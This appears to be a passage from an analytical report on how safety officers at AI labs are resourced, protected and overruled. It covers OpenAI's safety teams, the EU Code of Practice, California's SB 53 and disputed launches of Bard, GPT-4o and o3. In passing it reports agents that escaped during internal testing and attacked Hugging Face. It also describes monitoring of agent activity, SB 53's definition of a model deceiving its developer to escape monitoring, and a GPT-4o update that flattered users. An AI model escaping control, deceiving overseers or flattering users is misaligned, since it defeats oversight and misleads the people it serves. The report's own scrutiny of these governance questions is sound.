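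When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. This was less than it sounded, because if a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the old total is only 2% of the new one. The wording also left unclear whether the team would get its share at once or gradually.

*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that its computing allocation had never come close to 20% and that leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike had resigned earlier that month, within days of the launch of GPT-4o, whose testing some staff later described as rushed. He wrote on X that he had long disagreed with leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He added that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat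 to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer answer, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's record, wrote that there was no proven playbook for building such powerful AI, and accepted that meeting their safety standards might delay releases. They didn't address the 20%. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which gave him a competitor's interest in OpenAI's reputation, but his complaint about computing power is specific and matches what *Fortune*'s sources described. When a company refuses a safety team the chips it needs to run experiments, those experiments produce no findings to dispute, and the refusal looks like an ordinary budget decision.

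OpenAI now ties the computing power for some of its safety work to the activity being monitored. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This figure isn't comparable to the 2023 promise, because it covers only monitored activity and the computing power goes to monitoring rather than research. But the rule behind it is harder to evade. Above a certain level of capability, reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools must be monitored, so the computing power for monitoring grows with the work it covers and nobody has to request it each quarter. A safety officer's tests could get their computing power the same way, through a fixed allocation from every large training run.

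### Less independent, or closer to the work

OpenAI ended another team in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the Mission Alignment team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. By August Achiam had left too. The team promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. It didn't judge models, so its end is weak evidence about launch decisions, but it adds to a series of closures that makes people suspicious. TNW counts the Superalignment, AGI readiness and Preparedness teams as three safety structures that OpenAI has dismantled.

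OpenAI's reporting lines are better evidence than the departures for the suspicion that safety staff have lost their independence. Safety is now part of research, and the executives who want the models released also appoint the people who advise on them. The departures may just show that OpenAI has trouble keeping executives in general. Business Insider counted twelve who had left in 2026, and the heads of revenue and applications gave up their posts that summer, the head of revenue after less than a year.

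The older arrangement had also failed to prevent the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, when the Preparedness team still existed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The allegations are untested, and an OpenAI spokesperson objected in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. The attack happened during internal testing, while the framework dealt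 mostly with releases, so the team may have had little say over the environment that failed.

The more favourable interpretation is that OpenAI moved safety work closer to the people who build the models. TNW points out that warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, and that its assessors may be far from the engineering. The monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced after July show how closeness can help. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, whereas under the launch procedure such doubt can only lead to advice. Glaese also told reporters that researchers whose training runs didn't meet the new security requirements couldn't proceed with their work until they complied.

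These rules came after an attack on another company, when the case for stopping was obvious to everyone. They also cover the easier kind of decision, since pausing a suspicious run for an afternoon delays a team a little, while holding back a finished model for three months may lose the company customers and a good part of its valuation. Working next to the engineers helps safety staff less when they have to tell a research chief that the whole model should wait, and the 2026 changes seem to have made that conversation harder. The changes probably made OpenAI more likely to notice a dangerous model, but also more dependent on a few executives' willingness to hold it back. It did hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that autumn.

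The board's committee is the main check on those executives, and it may soon have better information. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and the engineers themselves. If their reports reach the committee before a launch, its members can compare the leadership's briefing with one from people OpenAI's executives don't manage. The chief executive or the board would still decide whether to delay the launch.

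## What European and American rules give the officer

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own policies and reorganise their safety staff, but some outside rules now limit how they do it. An officer might want such rules to provide independence from the people who build the models, resources for testing them, information about the company's decisions, and protection from punishment for giving a warning. The European rules offer the most independence and resources, and California's offer the most protection, but neither set gives the officer a veto.

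### Separate jobs in the European Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to the public that is specific to the most capable models. Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* presents the Code's safety chapter with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

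The chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four tasks. A company automatically meets this part of the Code if it assigns them as follows:

| Task | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or another independent body | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces the risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Managing the risk from their models and responding to serious incidents |
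| Support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither research nor product development, such as a chief risk officer | Carrying out risk assessments, and helping and checking on the owners |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate |

The Code's division of responsibilities is close to the three lines of defence, with the board's oversight as a separate task. The safety officer's job falls under support and monitoring, where the Code is strict about conflicts of interest. A chief science officer who also serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer wouldn't qualify. OpenAI, where safety is now part of research, would need an executive outside research to monitor risk.

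Neither company is necessarily in breach, because the Code lets companies divide the work in other ways that suit their structure. *EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warned that the Code's guidelines might conflict with the way companies already assign responsibility. The Code also doesn't require small and mid-sized firms to separate monitoring from research. That is sensible for most start-ups, but less so for a small one that trains a frontier model.

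An officer who is independent of research may still depend on the chief executive. The Code doesn't specify who sets the monitoring executive's pay or who can dismiss them, and it doesn't give that executive a right to address the board committee. An officer could reach the board through the auditor, but probably too late to affect an imminent launch.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires management to make sure that the people with these four tasks get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, but sets no minimum. OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team did name a figure, though nobody outside the company could enforce it. The Code's reporting rules may help an officer more. For each model, the company has to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission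 that supervises these companies, a report describing the access and resources its internal testers had. An executive who cuts the testing budget therefore knows that a regulator may read about it.

The Code also allows a company to develop or release a model only if the company has judged the systemic risk acceptable, using criteria it set beforehand and a safety margin that allows for errors such as poor elicitation. Otherwise, the company must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model, and then assess it again. An officer can cite this rule in an argument, but the Code doesn't make the officer the judge of what risk is acceptable.

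The company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. The report doesn't have to mention disagreement among the company's staff. It is due by the day of release, though the company can sometimes send the full version up to 15 working days later if it files a shorter one first. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch. At least once a year, it must also review how well it has followed its own policy, including any breaches and the reasons for them.

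The Code is weaker on protection. Companies promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code gives examples of its signs, such as staff being able to challenge decisions, staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities on reasonable grounds. But these are only examples, so a company could satisfy some and neglect others. A separate EU directive protects whistleblowers, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code thought gaps remained. They asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for AI whistleblowers, who would have the same rights as people who use the national channels.

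### What signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on responsibility. Meta refused to sign, claiming the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

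Meta did not sign the Code but still has to obey the AI Act. Signing changes how a company proves compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and model access. An officer at Google, which signed, can therefore cite the Code's rule separating monitoring from research, whereas an officer at Meta would have to argue that the Act requires something equivalent.

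Signatories can withdraw at any time, so the Code can't give an officer lasting security. But a company that withdrew during an internal dispute would probably attract the regulator's attention. That attention has mattered more since August 2, 2026. From that date, the Commission can demand information, access models or have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

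### Whistleblowers under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier safety policy and comply with it. A company that breaks its own policy faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

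An officer who reports a breach of the policy is therefore reporting a breach of the law, which helps most when the policy is specific. If the policy requires a certain test before release, a company that skips the test has broken it. But a chief executive of OpenAI who rejects the advisory group's recommendation may have fully complied with the company's policy. This difference gives companies a reason to write vaguer policies. SB 53 requires them to publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a policy becomes vaguer.

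The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The definition clearly covers a safety officer and the employees who test for such dangers, but it may not cover a product engineer who happens to see an alarming result. The late amendments also removed contractors from the protections, which could leave out outside testers.

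Employees who don't qualify can still use California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. They could report that the company had broken its published policy, but they would have less protection if they warned of a danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a model helping to create a biological weapon. The employee may then tell:

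- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters because an employer can usually find another complaint about someone who has objected for months. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up.

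Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and a good-faith belief is enough to make a report. Whoever makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its senior executives and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. A warning therefore reaches the board even if the chief executive would prefer to keep it quiet. Neither OpenAI's advisory group nor the Code's monitoring executive can be sure of getting a warning that far. However, a report made just after one quarterly briefing could wait almost three months for the next, and the model may be on sale by then. The channel may also give a safety officer little anonymity, since only a few people might know the test result reported.

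In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) thought SB 53's protections fell short but credited the law with protecting internal reports and making companies remind staff of their rights. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These summaries will give some evidence of how much employees use the protections.

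### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not require them. Illinois went further with its SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and that large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance.

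The first duties under Illinois's frontier AI law, including those on whistleblowers, begin on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits and the duties concerning large developers' safety policies follow a year later. The whistleblower rules include confidential channels for employees' concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also regulates auditors' access and the publication of their results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

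An annual audit gives outsiders information but gives the officer no power over a launch. If a company skips a test before a March launch and the auditor discovers this in December, the model will have been on sale for nine months. The audit may still influence the launch decision, because an executive who overrules the officer knows that an outsider may later examine the records. The officer therefore has a good reason to put objections in writing.

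The White House accord of September 2026 has similar elements, but it is a promise with no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, as did Meta, which had refused to sign the European Code. An officer could appeal to the committee, and the auditor could give the board a second source of information.

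### A disputed launch in California

Suppose a large Californian lab's published policy requires new biological-weapons tests whenever further training substantially improves a model. The safety officer thinks the latest training has improved the model that much, but the chief executive disagrees and wants to launch in ten days without the tests.

The officer can first send the chief executive a written objection. SB 53 protects this because the chief executive has authority over the officer, and because skipping a required test would violate the law. The officer needs only reasonable cause, so even a mistaken objection can be protected. The objection also puts some pressure on the company. By launch day, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the policy, and it may not materially mislead the public about its compliance. A statement made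 reasonably and in good faith is exempt, but that defence would be harder to use if the company had ignored a detailed warning.

If the chief executive doesn't change course, the officer can tell another covered employee who has the power to investigate. SB 53 may not protect the officer for going directly to one director, since a single director may not count as having authority over the officer. Reports made through the anonymous channel reach the directors, but the company can wait until the next quarterly briefing to pass them on.

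The officer doesn't have to try any of this first and can go straight to the Attorney General through the state's whistleblower hotline. But the $1 million penalty for breaking the policy is small. A lab that expects to lose $50 million from each week of delay would lose more than that in four hours. A public lawsuit might hurt the company much more. SB 53 itself doesn't let the Attorney General stop a launch, but he can ask a court for stronger remedies under other laws, as he did in his November complaint against OpenAI.

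Its protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or European regulators. If the lab had signed the Code, punishing the officer for contacting the AI Office would count as a sign of a poor risk culture, but that would do little to help an officer who had been fired.

Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires the company to wait for an investigation, to accept the officer's view of what "substantially" means, or to tell the board about the disagreement before the launch. Management could probably remove the test from the policy, launch the model, and publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days later.

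Management would have a harder time under a policy like Anthropic's, where the officer decides what the policy means and the board has to approve any change. If the officer ruled that the improvement was substantial and the company launched anyway, the Attorney General would have a much clearer case that it had broken its own policy.

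## Three disputed launches at Google and OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and an update to it in April 2025, all before SB 53 or the European Code existed. Staff objected to each launch or to how the company prepared it, and the companies went ahead each time. Much of what outsiders know comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. These employees can reveal what a company won't publish, but those who are content with a decision rarely contact reporters, and readers can't tell how close a source was to the decision. The 2025 update is better documented because OpenAI itself explained how it had discounted its testers' doubts.

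### Bard and the word "experiment"

Google had built chatbots years before it released one. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article, cites three people who said Google had judged its 2020 chatbot Meena too risky to release. Two Google researchers who had developed a powerful chatbot quit after management stalled its release, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. In the autumn of 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, who helped lead Google's AI research, told the Associated Press that it wouldn't be responsible for Google to let people produce material in bulk without any controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public four weeks after that interview, according to Fortune (2023).

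By December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Employees said the leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that chief executive Sundar Pichai was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, who attended, described the meeting to her staff in a recording that the Times reviewed. She said Walker called AI the company's priority, asked the executives for their concerns and said, "Let's get in line." Some replied that they would maintain safety standards.

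Gennai ran the Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against Google's published AI principles, so she was the closest thing to a safety officer for this launch. Google scored its products on several measures of readiness. In December Gennai told her group that a product still had to score 100% on child safety but might need only 80 or 85% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. She gave the need for faster releases as the reason. Nobody reported any new evidence that biased answers did less harm than Google had thought, though 80% may still be a sensible minimum.

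Microsoft, Google's rival, also overrode warnings from its staff. About ten months before Bard came out, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had written that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft added the chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The following month, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later. He thought the first company into a new market wins in the long run, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. Communications Today also reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that six years of work on AI ethics had let the company move quickly and thoughtfully. Microsoft laid off the last members of one of its largest ethics teams in mid-March,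 though Crampton said hundreds of employees still worked on the subject.

The pressure also came from colleagues. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees. A safety reviewer in such a company has to disappoint people at every level, many of whom believe the reviewer is why they are losing to competitors.

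Google announced Bard in February 2023. The chatbot made a factual error in a recorded demonstration, and the share price of Google's parent company fell sharply, as Fortune (2023) reported that week. Employees who tested Bard before its release described more dangerous errors. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. A message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it drew nearly 7,000 views. The employees were reporting impressions and did not measure how often Bard went wrong, but they gave specific examples that anyone at Google could have checked.

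In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group formally warned against releasing Bard. Their risk evaluation recommended blocking the launch because they believed Bard wasn't ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said she had overruled the evaluation. The same people may have spoken to both news organisations, so Bloomberg's article may not be independent confirmation.

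Gennai gave a different account. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. That group approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions. She also said the reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment.

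The accounts conflict over how Gennai treated the severity of the risks, but they are compatible on the recommendation. She could have added risks to the list and still deleted the sentence saying they were too great, and her reply to the Times reads more like a reason for deleting it than a denial. Neither article establishes whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch, which is the most important question. Any new product comes with a list of risks, so without the recommendation, executives could have read this one without learning that the reviewers thought Google shouldn't accept them.

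Relabelling the product as an experiment therefore changed the reviewers' authority. Reviewers who recommend a delay have advisory power, and somebody has to reject their advice before the launch can go ahead. In Gennai's interpretation, reviewers of an experiment could only describe its dangers, so their power was closer to a right to be informed. Google could then launch without anyone having to explain why the reviewers were wrong.

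There is a decent case for calling Bard an experiment. Google opened it only to some users on March 21, and a small release reveals problems that no internal test would find while exposing fewer people to them. The company said it chose a limited experiment because of the internal debates, so the warnings may have made the launch smaller. Some employees also thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. But an experiment normally has a fixed size and an agreed result that would end it. Neither article mentions a condition under which Google would have withdrawn Bard, and within weeks the company said it would soon build generative AI into its search engine. A small release is also no safer for the people in it, since someone who followed Bard's diving advice would have been in as much danger as the user of a finished product.

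The evidence that competition changed the company's attitude is stronger for Google than in either of the OpenAI cases. Google went from Ghahramani's refusal to a public release in under five months, and its leaders declared the emergency soon after ChatGPT's success. The technology may have improved in that time, but surely not enough to explain the reversal. The evidence about the edited document is weaker. Gennai said she made the change because of the reviewers' proper role, and nobody has published a message in which an executive told her to make it.

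Both articles appeared within about a month of Bard's launch, too early to show whether it had hurt anyone, but they describe how the launch affected the staff who were meant to give warnings. Workers told Bloomberg that Google had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new tools, and several thought speaking up had become futile. Google answered that responsible AI remained a top priority. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside a few areas, such as research papers, cloud deals and products involving biometrics or children. A product team that expected objections could therefore often avoid them by not requesting a review.

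### GPT-4o and a date set before the tests

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024. It was the company's first big chance to use the trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In July the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the framework's tests into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three unnamed people said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

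In October, Fortune's *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) quoted a source who said that safety teams had pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date couldn't move.

OpenAI disputed much of this in its replies to reporters and in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a long safety report it published in August, almost three months after the launch.

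| Point in dispute | Unnamed sources | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why May 13 | To take attention from Google's developer conference the next day | Only the company's own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates |
| Time for the tests | Nine days, with some staff working more than 20 hours a day | One "squeezed" week, which was long enough |
| State of the tests at launch | Not entirely finished or verified | A final round of tests took place before the launch |
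| Risk from persuasion | A later result suggested "high" | "Medium", and flawed methods explain the later result |

The two sides may partly be describing different tests. According to the system card, OpenAI tested the model throughout its development, not just at the end. More than 100 outside testers also tried to make it misbehave between early March and late June. They concentrated on spoken conversation, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, and this supports its statement to the Post that it had held some features back for further safety work. The staff who complained were probably talking about the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, on something close to the final model. OpenAI could have rushed those tests even if it spent months on safety in general.

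A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, described precautions missing from the complaints. In April he had warned Murati and other leaders that the schedule would be tight, and they agreed on a fallback. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team rehearsed the procedure for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to study the results.

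The fallback was a good idea, and other safety officers could copy it. Asking a company to present last month's version is a much smaller request than asking it to cancel a launch, so the company might agree. The fallback works only if the tests are finished in time and somebody has time to read the results. The unnamed sources disputed that the tests were finished in time, and OpenAI's own representative conceded that the time to read the results was limited.

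The staff who complained about GPT-4o objected that nobody could know yet whether it was safe. They weren't claiming it was dangerous. Many expected it to pass, and the safety team's preliminary view was that OpenAI could release it. When a company fixes the launch date first, it launches unless somebody finds a serious problem in time, instead of waiting until it has enough evidence that the model is safe. NASA's contractors had met the same reversal of the burden of proof before the Challenger launch. If a test gives a doubtful result on day eight of nine and would take a week to repeat, the tester can report the doubt but can't resolve it before the launch, and a doubt is a weak reason to cancel an event the whole company is preparing for.

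More time for testing might have changed GPT-4o's persuasion rating. OpenAI's testers had measured how far the model's political articles and chatbot conversations changed people's opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. The model's material wasn't more persuasive overall, but it did better than the writers' in three of twelve cases. The advisory group recommended rating the model as borderline medium. According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that the model might belong in the high category. Under the framework, OpenAI wouldn't release a model rated high until it had reduced the risk.

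OpenAI may well be right that the later tests were flawed. Persuasion is difficult to measure, and a small change in method could change a borderline model's rating. But that difficulty also makes the original rating less certain. If the higher result had come before the launch, OpenAI would have had to settle the question while a delay was still possible. Because it came afterwards, the argument was about a product that OpenAI said hundreds of millions of people had used safely. Heavy use without an obvious disaster is decent evidence that a model isn't helping people build weapons, but poor evidence about persuasion, because people whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief don't usually notice and complain.

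Later evidence mostly supported the staff's expectation that the model would pass. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in GPT-4o's ability to carry out long tasks independently. Apollo Research, which tests whether models might deceive their developers, thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Both did this work after OpenAI had released the text version. Their findings are reassuring about GPT-4o but are little evidence of whether the procedure was sound, because a rushed test and a careful one will usually give the same result unless the model is dangerous.

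The case that OpenAI chose the date because of Google is fairly strong. The sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had known about Google's plans and wanted to prevent any story of Google pulling ahead, and the launch came one day before the conference. OpenAI's denial doesn't explain that timing, though the timing could be a coincidence. The Post's sources complained about the date the leaders had fixed, but didn't blame Google for it. Nobody has published an internal document that would settle the question.

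### From a promise of more time to shorter tests

After the GPT-4o launch, the Preparedness representative said his team had told itself, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI hadn't cut corners but had committed to giving the process more time in the future. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after Leike's resignation.

OpenAI released o1, a model designed to reason through harder problems, four months after GPT-4o, and its launch was also disputed. One source told Fortune that Altman pushed for a release almost as soon as training ended. Some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough, and leaders overruled teams under Murati who were convinced it wasn't ready. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board's safety committee, replied that the release had shown rigorous testing at every step. The source thought Altman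 mainly wanted to impress investors this time, as they were considering putting as much as $7 billion into the company. Competitive pressure can therefore speed up a launch even when no rival has a release planned that week, because the investors were constantly comparing OpenAI with its rivals.

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers just days to test its new model o3. GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that these sources blamed a wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats one current tester's description of the change as "reckless".

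The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the fall. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests, and a team can repeat tests much faster once it has built them. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is easy to believe for a test made up of a thousand questions with automatically marked answers.

Other tests are hard to automate. In its study of GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and then surveyed them again a week later to see whether any change of opinion had lasted, a wait that more computing power can't shorten. If testers have only a few days, they have to leave such a study out or run it on an earlier version of the model. OpenAI did test earlier versions, known as checkpoints, and a former technical employee called this bad practice because development continued afterwards.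 The company replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Testing a checkpoint may be enough when the remaining work only changes the model's tone, but testers can't be sure of that without testing the final version as well.

The sources also complained about missing tests for misuse. OpenAI had committed to giving models further training on material about, say, dangerous biology, to see how capable a determined attacker could make them. According to the Financial Times, the company had done this only with older, less capable models, which is a failure of elicitation. OpenAI answered that no standard required such training and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. It was right that no standard required the training in April 2025, when companies tested their models under promises they had written themselves.

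The report is hard to reconcile with Held's promise. Nobody has published how long o3's tests took, but "days" can't be much longer than the week given to GPT-4o, and o3 was more capable. A promise of more time protects a safety officer only if it specifies how much. Otherwise an executive can add a day to the next test and say the company has kept its word, or argue that better tools have made the extra day unnecessary.

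### The update that users liked

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people, a fault the company called sycophancy. The updated model praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days and described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

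The flattery came partly from the training. In the last stages of training, a model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones that score well. OpenAI had added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. The new score and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main score, which had kept the flattery in check.

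The candidate then did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Staff called this version HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it the next day.

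The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff judge the model's behavior by talking to it. According to one member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team thought that HH felt off and was too eager to keep a conversation going and to agree with the user. OpenAI confirmed the outline of this account, writing that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off and that it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of those subjective impressions. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

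The company and its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the testers used that word among themselves and a vaguer one in their feedback. In that case, the decision-makers may have received a much weaker warning than the testers thought they had given.

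Neither account names the person who decided. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and his team treated how often people returned to the chatbot as an important measure of success. The formal safety procedure hardly applied, because the tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track overall progress, and it had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers' unease had no official weight, so nobody at OpenAI had to overrule a safety officer.

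OpenAI gave more weight to a measured gain than to its testers' unmeasured worry. That is often reasonable, because experts' hunches about what users want are frequently wrong, which is why companies run A/B tests. But this user test couldn't answer the testers' objection, since users would like HH whether it was better or just flattered them. The testers' evidence was more relevant, even though it was only a feeling. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' approval, which made that approval an even weaker check on the result.

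An average over many users would also have hidden harm to a few. After releasing a safer model in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 of them, and even if the update made all 70 much worse, the overall score would barely move. Some of them might even raise it, since a person who believes a chatbot has revealed profound truths to them will probably keep using it. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may result from loneliness rather than cause it, but either way it was an unreliable sign that a product was doing people good.

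OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Few other industries could recall a product on that scale in a day, and executives who know they can do so will be readier to launch despite doubts. That is tolerable when the flaw is an irritating personality, but much less so when a model reveals how to make a weapon, because nobody can withdraw the information afterwards.

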